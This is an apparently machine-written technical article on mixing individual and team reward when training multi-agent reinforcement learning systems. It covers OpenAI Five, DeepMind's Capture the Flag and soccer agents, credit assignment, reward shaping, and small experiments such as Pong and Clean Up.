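# Mixing individual and team reward in agents trained to play team games

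## Individual reward and team reward in team games

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by giving it a numerical reward after its actions and adjusting it to earn more. When several agents play on the same team, the designer has to decide which of them to reward for each success. In Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, teammates win or lose together. But when a player kills a computer-controlled creature, only that player gets the gold, which they spend on making their own character stronger. A designer can reward each agent for the gold it collects, reward all five for winning, or combine the two.

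Individual reward is reward an agent receives for events that it caused or that happened to it alone, such as earning gold. Team reward is reward that every member of a team receives for the same event or result, such as a win. One way to combine them is a mixing weight (τ), a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much of an agent's reward is the team average and how much is its own. OpenAI used this method in OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 system. Another way is to let each agent learn from a reward of its own and use match results to decide which agents to keep, as DeepMind did with its agents for Capture the Flag and simulated soccer.

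### Learning from reward

At each time step an agent receives an observation and picks an action. Its policy, the rule for picking actions, is in these systems a neural network that takes in the agent's observations so far and outputs a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected sum of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so a reward counts slightly less for each step it is delayed.

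*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) converts the discount factor γ into a horizon, which is the duration of one step divided by 1 − γ. A step in OpenAI Five lasted 0.133 seconds, so a γ of 0.9993 gave a horizon of about 180 seconds. A reward that far off counts for roughly 37% of an immediate one. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 steps, so at the start of a game, the reward for winning at the end is discounted to less than a millionth of its full value.

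Besides discounting, there is the problem of credit assignment, which means working out which agent, and which of its many actions, led to a reward. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and calls it "extremely doubtful" that a win or a loss contains enough information to solve it. If a team opens well but loses because of a blunder half an hour later, training penalizes the opening along with the blunder, and it takes a very large number of games to separate the two.

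How bad this is in practice depends on the set-up. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) reports that Capture the Flag agents rewarded only for the match result learned nothing. OpenAI's agents did learn from the result alone, though much more slowly than usual. The horizons may explain some of the difference. OpenAI extended its horizon to an hour for that run, while the Capture the Flag settings (15 decisions a second, γ of 0.99) give a horizon of less than seven seconds.

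The usual remedy is shaped reward, which is frequent extra reward for events that designers think lead to winning. In OpenAI Five, a hero (the character a player controls) earned 0.006 for each unit of gold, lost 1 for dying and earned 5 for winning. At the start of a game, about 830 units of gold were therefore worth as much as a win. If designers choose the reward weights badly, agents can learn to collect things rather than to win.

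Potential-based shaping, one form of shaped reward, provably avoids this. It gives every state of the game a number Φ and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the agent's reward at each step. If Φ is zero when the game ends, the discounted bonuses over a whole game sum to a term that depends only on the starting state. The agent's actions cannot change that term, so the best policy stays the best. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used potential-based shaping for teams whose members earned a reward only once all of them had finished their tasks. Each agent received a potential-based bonus for finishing its own task, and an ablation (an experiment that removes or changes one component to measure its effect) showed that the bonus was crucial to learning optimal policies. Berner and colleagues modelled their own reward loosely on potential-based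 shaping but note that the guarantee does not cover it.

Training a team with a shared reward requires assigning credit among teammates as well as over time. When five heroes share a reward for a destroyed tower, training has to determine which of a hero's last few thousand actions mattered and whether that hero contributed at all. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call the rewards an agent receives because of teammates' unseen actions "spurious". They also describe the "lazy agent" problem. Suppose two soccer players learn from the number of goals their team scores, and one becomes the better shot. The weaker player's attempts turn out worse on average, so it learns to stop shooting and never improves.

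Individual reward removes much of this confusion. According to Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, a shared reward adds noise that grows with the number of agents, while separate rewards speed up learning but can leave the agents playing poorly together. The problem with shared reward also arises in teams of language models, where uniform credit gives a pivotal message the same weight as routine chatter, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026).

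### What to look for in a match

Selfish play is behaviour that raises an agent's own reward at the team's expense, such as taking a kill a teammate could use better or, in soccer, dribbling into two defenders while a teammate stands free. The term doesn't imply a motive. Play is selfish only if the team would have done better otherwise, so uneven totals among teammates are poor evidence of it. Later versions of OpenAI Five, for example, concentrated resources on their strongest heroes, as good human teams do on purpose.

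*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) defines free riding as putting in less effort than is best for the group while benefiting from the work of others. In its example, a member of a six-person team considers working five extra hours. She would bear all five hours herself but receive only a sixth of the gain. Free riding requires that each member individually bear the burden of their own effort. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) analyses a game with this property, in which two players share one reward. The rules treat both players alike, but in some stable outcomes one player works and the other free rides.

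In Dota 2, a player's reason to hold back could be the risk of dying. OpenAI's reward table penalized only the hero who died but rewarded all five heroes for destroying a tower, so a hero could stay out of the attack and still receive the tower reward. An observer could look for a player who is regularly absent when there is dangerous work to do. The soccer player that stopped shooting looks much the same, but it stopped because its shots lowered the shared reward, and holding back saves it no effort.

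Role specialization means that teammates settle into different, complementary jobs, such as attacking and defending. One player should stay near its own base and the other near the opponents' for most of a match, and again in the next match. Two players who keep swapping places may be working together well, but they have no settled roles. Specialization is harder to interpret in Dota 2 because its heroes have unique abilities, so some division of labour comes with the game. In Capture the Flag and the soccer game, all players have the same abilities.

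Copies of one network behave identically when they receive identical inputs, so Sunehag and colleagues gave agents role labels in tasks that required specialists. OpenAI Five used five copies of one network, each with an input indicating which hero it controlled.

Coordination means that an agent acts on what its teammates are doing in a way that helps the team. Passing is one example. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) counted a pass whenever two players of the same team kicked the ball one after the other, and separately counted passes of more than 10 metres. The long passes are better evidence of coordination, because two players scrambling around the ball will produce short ones by accident. Liu and colleagues also placed a teammate to the left or right of the player with the ball and checked whether that player's choice depended on the teammate's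 position. This tests coordination more directly than counting passes.

### Opponents, ratings and populations

In self-play, an agent plays against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that self-play can settle on inferior strategies. Some games are also non-transitive. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock does not beat paper. An agent that trains only against its latest self can cycle through such strategies without improving. OpenAI Five trained against its newest policy in 80% of games and against older ones in the other 20%. In a team game, pure self-play is also limited because the agent's teammates are copies too, so it never has to work with a partner that has different habits.

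Measuring progress takes a scale. An Elo rating is a skill number computed from match results, and differences between ratings predict the chance of winning. For two players with ratings a and b, the formula is:

P(first player wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Equal ratings give a P of 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64% and a lead of 400 gives 91%. After a match, the first player's rating changes by K(s − P), where s is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K scales the change. The second player's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Liu and colleagues set K to only 0.1 because luck affected their soccer results so much, so a win between equals changed each rating by 0.05. For teams, DeepMind added up the members' ratings in Capture the Flag and averaged them in soccer. OpenAI used a related system, TrueSkill.

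A single number per player, such as an Elo rating, cannot represent who beats whom in a non-transitive game. A player who always chooses rock will rise in the ratings if enough scissors players enter the tournament. Liu and colleagues found a rock-paper-scissors cycle among their own trained teams.

Population-based training (PBT) uses ratings during training. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a way to adjust settings such as the learning rate while training runs, instead of fixing them beforehand. Many agents train at once. Every so often, an agent compares its fitness, the score that determines which agent copies which, with another agent's. If it is far enough behind, it copies the other's network and settings, randomly changes some of the settings (by 20% up or down, for instance) and continues training.

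It is useful in team games that fitness can differ from what the agents learn to maximize. An agent can learn from rewards for its own actions while selection depends on whether its team wins. If copying and random changes also adjust the weights on those rewards, the population drifts over time towards weights that produce winners. Jaderberg and colleagues concede that the procedure is greedy, because it favours whatever raises fitness soon, which may not be what would raise it most in the long run.

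### The three games

In Dota 2, two teams defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and the game ends when one team destroys the "ancient", a structure in the other's base. Players gather gold and experience to strengthen their heroes, and they see only the parts of the map near their own team's units and buildings. OpenAI Five played a version limited to 17 of the 117 heroes, with a few items removed. Hand-written scripts handled some tasks, such as buying equipment.

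DeepMind trained the Capture the Flag agents in teams of two, in a modified version of the shooter Quake III Arena. The maps were randomly generated, and the agents saw only the pixels of a first-person view. A player scores by touching the flag in the opponents' base and carrying it home, but the capture counts only if the player's own flag is safe at its base, so a team that never defends may be unable to score. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their base and makes them drop any flag they carry. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

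The soccer game also has two players per team and runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each player is a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head. It can accelerate, turn and jump, and it kicks by spinning. Players pass through one another, so there are no fouls, and an automatic throw-in returns the ball when it leaves the pitch. A match ends at the first goal or after 45 seconds, so each player makes at most 900 decisions.

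The individual and team levels enter these systems at different points:

| System | What each agent learns from | Where the team result enters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five (5 a side) | Reward for its own gold, experience, health and deaths, plus equal payments to all five for buildings and the win | In the reward itself: a mixing weight, which OpenAI named team spirit, blends each hero's reward with the team average |
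| Capture the Flag (2 a side) | Its own evolved weights on 13 kinds of game event | In selection: match results decide which agents pass on their networks and reward weights |
| MuJoCo soccer (2 a side) | Its own evolved weights on goals scored, goals conceded, running towards the ball and moving the ball towards the goal | In selection, through Elo ratings |

The evolved rewards in the DeepMind systems include some team reward. A teammate's capture is one of the 13 events, and a goal in soccer counts for both players, so evolution can also change how much team reward an agent learns from.

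The evidence on the effects of these arrangements varies considerably in strength. Researchers can prove which behaviour a reward favours, but only under assumptions that a game like Dota 2 may not meet. Small experiments that change only the reward give the best evidence of cause and effect, though their environments are simple. Large training runs are too expensive to repeat for every variation, and Berner and colleagues chose many details, some of them major, without full ablations. One of the Capture the Flag ablations changes only the reward weights, from fixed to evolved. Another replaces the match result with the game's points, which changes both how often reward arrives and who earns it. Matches with people test a finished agent as a whole, so a victory over champions is weak evidence about which part of the training produced it.

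## What a mixed reward does to incentives and learning noise

Berner and colleagues define the reward of each hero in OpenAI Five by a short formula. If ρ_i is the raw reward that hero i earned, ρ̄ the average raw reward of its team and τ the mixing weight, the hero receives:

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄

At τ = 0, each agent receives its own raw reward, and at τ = 1, each receives the team average. In between, each agent puts a share τ of its raw reward into a pot, which the n team members divide equally. An agent therefore keeps 1 − τ + τ/n of its raw reward, and each teammate gets τ/n of it.

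Suppose a hero collects 100 units of gold, for a raw reward of 0.6. With five heroes and τ at 0.3, it keeps 0.456 and each of the other four gets 0.036, so the total is still 0.6. The total is unchanged for any τ, because the mixed rewards sum to (1 − τ)Σρ_i + nτρ̄, and nρ̄ is just Σρ_i. The mixing weight changes how the reward is divided but not how much the team receives. A high τ therefore can't correct a badly chosen raw reward. If the raw reward for gold is too large relative to the reward for winning, five agents at τ = 1 will together collect too much gold.

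The formula leaves team reward unchanged because each hero's amount already equals the team average. Destroying one of the outermost towers gives every hero a reward of 2.25 at any τ. An individual reward of the same size gives each hero only 0.45 at τ = 1.

### When an agent should leave a prize to a teammate

As an illustration, take a prize that is worth 1 unit of raw reward to an agent and k units to one of its teammates. If the agent takes the prize, its mixed reward rises by 1 − τ + τ/n. If it leaves the prize, its mixed reward rises by kτ/n. Leaving it pays when kτ/n is the larger of the two, and multiplying both sides by n/τ gives:

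k > 1 + n(1 − τ)/τ

The team as a whole gains whenever k is above 1, but an agent that maximizes its own mixed reward keeps the prize for any k between 1 and the threshold. In a team of five at τ = 0.3, it gives up the prize only if the teammate would gain more than about 12.7 times as much. The threshold falls to 6 at τ = 0.5 and 2.25 at τ = 0.8. At τ = 1 it is 1, so the agent's interest and the team's are the same.

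The k here has to include later rewards. Two heroes get the same gold for killing the same creature, so k exceeds 1 only if the teammate would turn the gold into more reward afterwards. Some of that later reward may be team reward. If leaving the prize also raises the team reward by w for each member, the agent should leave it when kτ/n + w exceeds 1 − τ + τ/n. Even at τ = 0, an agent in OpenAI Five had a reason to help its teammates, as long as the help led the team to destroy towers or win games.

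The formula also shares losses, which matters for free riding. Suppose joining an attack on an outer tower gives a hero a 50% risk of dying (a raw reward of −1). Ignoring all other rewards, at τ = 0 the hero should join only if its presence raises the chance of destroying the tower by more than 22 percentage points. At τ = 1 it bears only a fifth of the penalty, so the threshold falls to 4.4 points, which is also the threshold that maximizes the team's total reward.

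### What teammates' luck costs

These thresholds apply to agents that already know the effects of their actions. Those effects are harder to learn when the reward also depends on four other players. In a second illustration, teammates' raw rewards vary independently with the same variance σ², and an agent's action changes only its own raw reward, by δ on average. The agent keeps a share a = 1 − τ + τ/n of its own raw reward and receives a share b = τ/n of each teammate's.

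The action shifts the agent's mixed reward by aδ. The variance of that reward is a²σ² from the agent's own luck plus b²σ² from each of its n − 1 teammates. The number of samples it takes to measure an effect with a given relative precision is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the effect. Compared with τ = 0, the agent needs this many times more samples:

(a² + (n − 1)b²) / a² = 1 + (n − 1)(b/a)²

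The ratio a/b equals the threshold for k in the prize example, so one number determines both the incentive and the noise. For a team of five:

| Mixing weight τ | Share of its own reward an agent keeps | Share each teammate receives | Leaves a prize if k is above | Samples needed relative to τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | never leaves it | 1 |
| 0.3 | 76% | 6% | 12.7 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 10% | 6 | 1.11 |
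| 0.8 | 36% | 16% | 2.25 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1 | 5 |

Mixing in team reward adds most of its learning noise when τ is near 1. Weights enter the variance as squares, so at τ = 0.5 a teammate's luck, with a sixth of the weight of the agent's own, adds only 1/36 as much variance. As τ approaches 1, the agent's weight shrinks while its teammates' weights grow, so the ratio of a teammate's weight to the agent's rises steeply. The mixed reward itself varies less, because it averages five rewards, and at τ = 1 its variance is a fifth of σ². But the effect of the agent's action has also shrunk to a fifth, and the square of that effect to 1/25, so the variance relative to the squared effect is five times as large as at τ = 0.

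Teammates' rewards in a real game are rarely independent. In a lost fight, several heroes lose health and die together, so averaging their rewards cancels less of the noise. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of teammates, τ = 1 requires 15 times as many samples as τ = 0, compared with 5 times if rewards were independent, and even τ = 0.5 requires nearly twice as many. Training algorithms such as OpenAI's reduce the noise by subtracting a prediction of future reward, which removes the part of the luck that the network can predict.

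The result can also reverse if actions help teammates. Suppose an action raises the agent's own reward by δ and the teammates' rewards by mδ in total, again with independent luck. Full sharing (τ = 1) then needs n/(1 + m)² times as many samples as individual reward (τ = 0). For a team of five, the two need the same number when m is about 1.24. If the action raises all five rewards equally, full sharing needs only a fifth of the samples. If an action helps only a teammate, individual reward doesn't reflect the benefit, however many games the agent plays. If helping also lowers the agent's own reward, more data will only strengthen the agent's tendency not to help under individual reward.

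### Published results on local and shared reward

Two 2026 papers find the same scaling when reward is fully shared. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* splits the variance of an agent's learning signal into a part from its own exploration and N − 1 equal parts from its teammates' exploration. The number of games in each update has to grow in proportion to team size to keep the error constant. *Critical-State RL* proves a similar result for a single agent that makes K decisions with independent rewards and learns from their sum. Under its assumptions, the average learning signal stays the same, and the only difference is that learning needs about K times as many samples.

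Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved a more general limit for any algorithm that learns only from the team's average reward. In the game they use for the proof, each of n agents chooses once between two actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the other 0. The average can take only n + 1 values, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)^m reward sequences, and the learner can arrive at no more than that many policies. But the right actions can form 2^n patterns. The learner will therefore do badly on some pattern unless m is at least (0.32n − 1.39)/ln(n + 1), which grows almost in proportion to n.

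Bagnell and Ng give the example of 100,000 traffic lights, which might need on the order of 100,000 days to learn from total traffic flow. That figure ignores constants and logarithms. With them included, the theorem's lower bound is about 2,800 days. For a team of five, the bound is less than one trial, so the theorem is informative about very large teams but sets no useful limit for Dota 2 or for soccer with two players a side.

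If the learner can see each agent's local reward, the number of trials needs to grow only with the logarithm of n. This second theorem assumes that each agent directly influences a limited number of neighbours, that the learner knows who they are, and that it explores every local situation often enough. The algorithm uses local rewards to estimate how the whole system behaves, then chooses the joint policy with the highest total reward. It therefore keeps the team's objective, whereas a low mixing weight gives agents clearer information but also changes their objective. Bagnell and Ng also tried a simpler approach on a network of failure-prone computers, with each agent learning from its own reward. These agents learned much faster than agents given the global reward, but had no guarantee of reaching the best policy for the network.

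Two papers from 2026 try to reduce the noise while keeping the team objective. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* trains each agent on the team's reward minus an estimate of what the team would have received without that agent. The agent's action doesn't affect the estimate, so the expected learning signal stays the same, and the paper gives a condition under which the signal's variance falls.

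*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) tests a related idea on teams of language models. For one of the roles, an estimate of what the team would lose without the agent had 41% as much noise as shared reward in a team of three, and 9% as much in a team of nine. In teams of nine, agents trained on such an estimate beat agents trained on shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. In teams of three, a different low-noise signal brought no improvement, which fits the arithmetic above showing that small teams have less noise to remove. A winner-take-all reward did worse than shared reward in all eight small systems for which the paper calculated the learning signal exactly.

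### When shaped reward leaves incentives alone

The prize dilemma depends on the kind of individual reward that agents receive. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved the guarantee for potential-based shaping, along with a converse, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The converse is that any other bonus for moving between states can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. In a well-known case from 1998, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received reward for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in loops, collecting the reward repeatedly. With a potential-based bonus, a loop earns no net bonus because it ends at the same potential Φ at which it started.

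When several agents are learning, the best policy for one depends on the others, so there is no single best policy to preserve. Theorists instead use the Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended the earlier proofs to several agents in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that potential-based bonuses leave the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, and that other bonuses may not. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that each agent i can have its own potential Φ_i.

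This guarantee is weaker than the one for a single agent. If a two-player team does equally well with either player defending, shaping can change which player ends up defending. It can also lead the agents to a worse equilibrium, but only one that already existed without shaping.

If every individual bonus is potential-based, the mixed bonus is too, with potential (1 − τ)Φ_i + τΦ̄, where Φ̄ is the team's average potential. If the team's only other reward were a shared win, changing τ would then alter how fast the agents learned but not which outcomes were stable. OpenAI Five's reward for gold was not potential-based, because heroes kept the reward even after they had spent or lost the gold, whereas a potential-based bonus cancels out by the end of the game. A hero could therefore gain reward from gold that did nothing for the team, and τ determined how much.

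### How much sharing a game needs

Game theorists have asked how much players must care about the group before the best outcome for the group becomes stable. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) adds α times the group's total payoff to each player's payoff. It defines a game's selfishness level as the smallest α at which an outcome with the highest possible total becomes a Nash equilibrium. The paper shows that this approach is equivalent to several other models of altruism. One of these, which Chen and Kempe proposed in 2008, is identical to OpenAI's mixing formula. In a game with n players, α corresponds to a mixing weight of αn/(1 + αn).

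Apt and Schäfer calculate the level as a player's gain from departing from the group's best outcome, divided by the group's loss. An agent that takes the prize gains 1 and reduces its team's total reward by k − 1, so the level is 1/(k − 1). Converted to a mixing weight, this is n/(n + k − 1), the same threshold as before. In a team of five, if the prize is worth twice as much to a teammate, τ must be at least 5/6.

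Larger groups generally need more sharing. In a public goods game, players pay into a fund, and a central authority multiplies the money and divides it equally among everyone. If it doubles the money, Apt and Schäfer's formula implies a τ of 0.75 for five players and 0.89 for ten. In some games, including their version of the tragedy of the commons, the selfishness level is infinite, so no τ below 1 is enough. Once a weight is high enough to make the best outcome stable, any higher weight keeps it stable.

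Even when the best outcome is stable, there may be worse equilibria, and the agents may settle into one of them. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, therefore use a stricter standard, which requires cooperation to be each player's best choice whatever the others do. They calculate the largest share of its own reward that each player can keep while meeting this standard, if it splits the rest equally among the others. That share is the 1 − τ + τ/n from above.

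In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can either gain 1 by defecting or give 3 to the other player by cooperating. Two players can each keep up to three quarters of their reward (τ = 0.5) before defecting pays more than cooperating. With five players, each dividing the 3 among the other four, the limit falls to three sevenths (τ ≈ 0.71). Equal sharing gives away more reward than necessary when each player's cooperation helps only one particular teammate. Players can then pass a quarter of their reward to the one teammate whose choice affects them and keep the rest, however large the group. In the noise calculation above, this targeted sharing would need 1.11 times as many samples as individual reward, compared with 1.44 times for equal sharing among five.

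Sharing rewards equally, in any amount, does not determine which agent takes which role. Willis and colleagues construct a three-player game in which the group does best when exactly two players cooperate and the third defects. At τ = 0.6, each of the three such arrangements becomes a Nash equilibrium. But the players are interchangeable, and nothing in their rewards indicates who should defect. If two defect at once, the group's total falls from 7 to 5. Unequal transfers can solve the problem, but only if the players agree beforehand who will do what. A team of identical agents that needs one defender and one attacker faces a similar problem.

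Most video games are too complex for such calculations, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the thresholds by training agents. They first let the agents learn selfish habits and then increased sharing step by step. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back only if some remain on the patch. The average total harvest was 295 when an agent's own reward counted three times as much as a teammate's (a mixing weight of about 0.78) and 540 when it counted two and a half times as much (about 0.82). In Clean Up, where apples grow only if agents spend time cleaning a river, the threshold lay between 0.82 and 0.88.

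After the sharing began, one agent in Clean Up became a full-time cleaner. It picked no apples and received only its share of the others' harvest, so it would have earned nothing under purely individual reward. In both games, agents that had previously learned alone did better at the estimated threshold than with full team reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that the remaining self-interest made credit assignment easier, though they did not test this explanation separately. In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing brought no benefit. It was in the agents' own interest to eat the mushrooms that helped everyone, because this made more of them grow, but they failed to discover this without a gradual introduction to the game.

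### Predictions for experiments

If independent luck were the only difficulty, agents in a team of five should learn almost equally fast at any τ up to 0.5 and much more slowly close to 1. A large difference between τ = 0 and τ = 0.5 would suggest correlated rewards or a change in incentives. A high τ should do the most harm early in training, while agents are still learning skills that mainly affect their own reward. OpenAI gave a similar reason for starting with a low team spirit. A high τ should do better later, when further progress depends on helping teammates.

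Another testable prediction is that larger teams should need more extra samples to suppress selfish play. For agents to give up any prize worth more than twice as much to a teammate as to themselves, τ has to be 0.67 in a team of two, 0.83 in a team of five and 0.91 in a team of ten. Training at those weights takes 1.25, 2 and 3.25 times as many samples, respectively, as training on individual reward. Experiments with two players a side will therefore tend to understate how many extra samples a larger team needs.

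Whether an agent plays selfishly should also depend on how much more a prize is worth to a teammate. At τ = 0.8, each of five trained agents should give up a prize worth three times as much to a teammate but keep one worth twice as much, even though keeping it hurts the team. No such threshold should appear with potential-based individual rewards and a shared win. Roles are harder to predict from τ alone. A high τ makes it worthwhile for an agent to take a job that earns it little individual reward, as the cleaner did, but which agent takes the job should vary between training runs unless the game or the agents' inputs distinguish between them.

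## Small experiments that change only the reward

In a small game, researchers can train the same kind of agent dozens of times and change only how the agents share reward. If play differs more between reward schemes than between runs with the same scheme, the reward is the cause. Published experiments range from two agents playing Pong to 25 playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, and several use a version of the mixing weight.

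### Sharing penalties in Pong

In the video game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and a player scores when the other misses. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate network for each paddle, with only the screen image as input. A player who missed always lost 1. The other player received ρ, which was set to one of nine values from +1 (ordinary competitive Pong) to −1 (both players lose 1 when either misses). After 12.5 million training steps, the pair at each setting played ten test games.

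For ρ between 0 and −1, this scheme is equivalent to mixing rewards with weight τ. Suppose that, before mixing, only the player who misses is penalized. In a team of two, mixing gives that player 1 − τ/2 of the penalty and the other player τ/2. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which strategy is best, so we can rescale the first player's penalty to 1. The other player then loses τ/(2 − τ), which is −ρ.

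| ρ | Equivalent mixing weight τ | Hits per point | Wall bounces per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 |
| −0.25 | 0.40 | 5.2 | 0.60 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 6.2 | 0.38 |
| −0.75 | 0.86 | 410 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 1 | 655 | 0.01 |

Rallies lengthened only slightly as τ rose to 0.67 and became far longer above that. At full sharing, the two players sometimes moved to the top edge of the screen and hit the ball straight back and forth, which could go on indefinitely. Staying at the edge helped because the agents made a few random moves, and a random move there could take them in only one direction.

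The sudden change looks like the thresholds in the prize example, but it also depends on whether a pair happens to find the endless rally. The standard deviations at the last two settings are over 500, so the difference between 410 and 655 hits means little. All ten test games at a setting used the same trained pair, so they don't show how much the results would change with a second training run.

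Rally length by itself is a poor measure of coordination. Fully competitive players (ρ = 1) averaged 7.2 hits per point, more than the pairs at τ = 0.40 and 0.67, because both competitors had learned to return difficult balls. Wall bounces distinguish competition from cooperation better, since a shot that bounces off the walls is harder to return. The competitive players averaged 0.87 bounces per hit, and players hit straighter shots as they were penalized more for each other's misses.

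Sharing also did not stop players from avoiding the serve. After a point, the player who scored has to press a button to serve. Competitive players took about 114 frames on average. At every ρ of 0 or below, the delay was around 400 frames or more, which is about what random button presses would produce. These players could only lose reward by playing, so they avoided starting. No mixing weight can correct this, because the raw reward penalized misses but never rewarded a rally, which made refusing to serve in both players' interest.

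The Pong experiments show no evidence that some selfishness helps a team. The noise argument predicts roughly this for two players, since sharing reward fully only doubles the number of samples they need.

### When less than full sharing did better

The clearest gain from sharing only part of the reward comes from Clean Up, the game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans the river. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) trained six agents in three pairs. Each agent's reward was a weighted sum of its own apples, the average for its pair and the average for all six. The three weights, which they call the agent's credo, added up to 1. The researchers tried all 21 combinations of weights in steps of 0.2, with eight runs of each.

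Because every combination only redistributes reward, the average reward per agent is a fair measure of how well the group did. Purely individual reward gave the worst result of all. Full sharing among the six did better, but several partial mixes beat it by about a third. The table gives four of the combinations, with the sample requirement from the earlier noise formula, extended to unequal shares:

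| Weight on self / pair / all six | Share of its own reward an agent keeps | Samples needed relative to individual reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 / 1 | 17% | 6 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 / 0 / 0.8 | 33% | 1.8 | 305.5 |
| 0.2 / 0.8 / 0 | 60% | 1.44 | 299.4 |
| 0.4 / 0.6 / 0 | 70% | 1.18 | 249.8 |

The second row uses an ordinary mixing weight of 0.8 in a team of six. It beat full sharing by 33%, and the way the agents divided the work explains most of the difference. Under full sharing, the most common outcome was four cleaners and two pickers. The pickers collected over 700 apples each but could not pick everything the cleaners made available. With a weight of 0.2 on their own reward, two agents cleaned and four picked about 600 apples each.

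Too little sharing caused the opposite mistake. In the last row of the table, only one pair settled into one cleaner and one picker. In another pair, the agent that might have cleaned kept free riding, leaving to pick apples that other agents' cleaning had produced. With fewer than two full-time cleaners, the four main pickers averaged only a little over 400 apples each.

Under full sharing, no agent had a reason to free ride. All six would have earned more with two cleaners, so the four-cleaner outcome was a failure to learn. Radke and colleagues suspect that credit assignment was the problem, because a cleaner that tries picking apples receives only a sixth of the reward for each one, mixed with shares of the other five agents' rewards. At τ = 0.8 it receives a third. The sample requirements fit this explanation, since full sharing needed 6 times as many samples as individual reward, while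 the five best combinations needed between about 1.4 and 2 times as many.

Two of those five combinations gave no weight to an agent's own reward. One shared everything within the pair, and the other put 0.8 on the pair and 0.2 on the whole group. So the benefit in Clean Up may have come from sharing with fewer agents rather than from selfishness. A direct test, which Radke and colleagues did not run, would keep full sharing and reduce the noise in some other way, for example by subtracting an estimate of what the group would have earned without the agent.

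The illustrated runs also look better than average. If four pickers collected 600 apples each, the average across six agents would be 400, well above the reported 305.5, so some of the eight runs probably never reached that division of labour. Still, Willis and colleagues also found that agents in Clean Up did better with slightly less than full sharing. The result is fairly convincing for this game because two separate groups reached it. Radke and colleagues note, however, that earlier studies reported the highest rewards in Clean Up under full sharing.

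Their second experiment shows no such benefit. They put 25 agents into five teams and repeatedly paired them at random for a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent that cooperated lost 1, 2 or 3 units of reward and its partner gained 5. They ran the same 21 combinations five times each, with these three losses and three probabilities of meeting a teammate. Agents with purely individual reward learned to defect. Agents that shared all their reward among all 25 learned to cooperate with everyone, which is the best possible result, so no partial mix could beat it.

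Under the noise formula, sharing reward among 25 agents should require 25 times as many samples, but these agents had very little to learn and a million episodes in which to learn it. They saw only which team their partner belonged to, chose between two actions, and had no roles to divide up. Full sharing seems to hurt when agents must also learn a complicated skill or a division of labour.

Agents that shared reward only within their own team also learned to cooperate with outsiders in five of the nine settings, although Radke and colleagues calculated that incentives favoured cooperation in only one. They suggest that reward from teammates made cooperation look good in general. If so, the agents had not fully distinguished teammates from outsiders, and a calculation of the best strategy would have predicted their behaviour poorly.

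### Preferences as a second reward

*Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Durugkar, Liebman and Stone, 2020) found a larger advantage for mixed reward, but with an unusual kind of individual reward. Four predators chased one prey on a 10 × 10 grid and caught it by surrounding it on all four sides. They all received 1 for a catch and −1 if 100 steps passed without one. Each predator also had a preferred strategy, and its individual reward depended on how closely its actions resembled that strategy. Three of the four possible strategies could catch the prey, and the fourth was to move randomly.

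Durugkar and colleagues tried 23 combinations of preferences with many different sets of weights, and ran each case nine times. The best agents learned from a mix of their own preferences and the shared reward, rather than from the shared reward alone. Mixed reward also gave the best results in a second task, run eight times per case, in which four agents each played one of 12 notes and had to form a sequence of chords. Only 48 of the 20,736 possible combinations of notes were valid chords.

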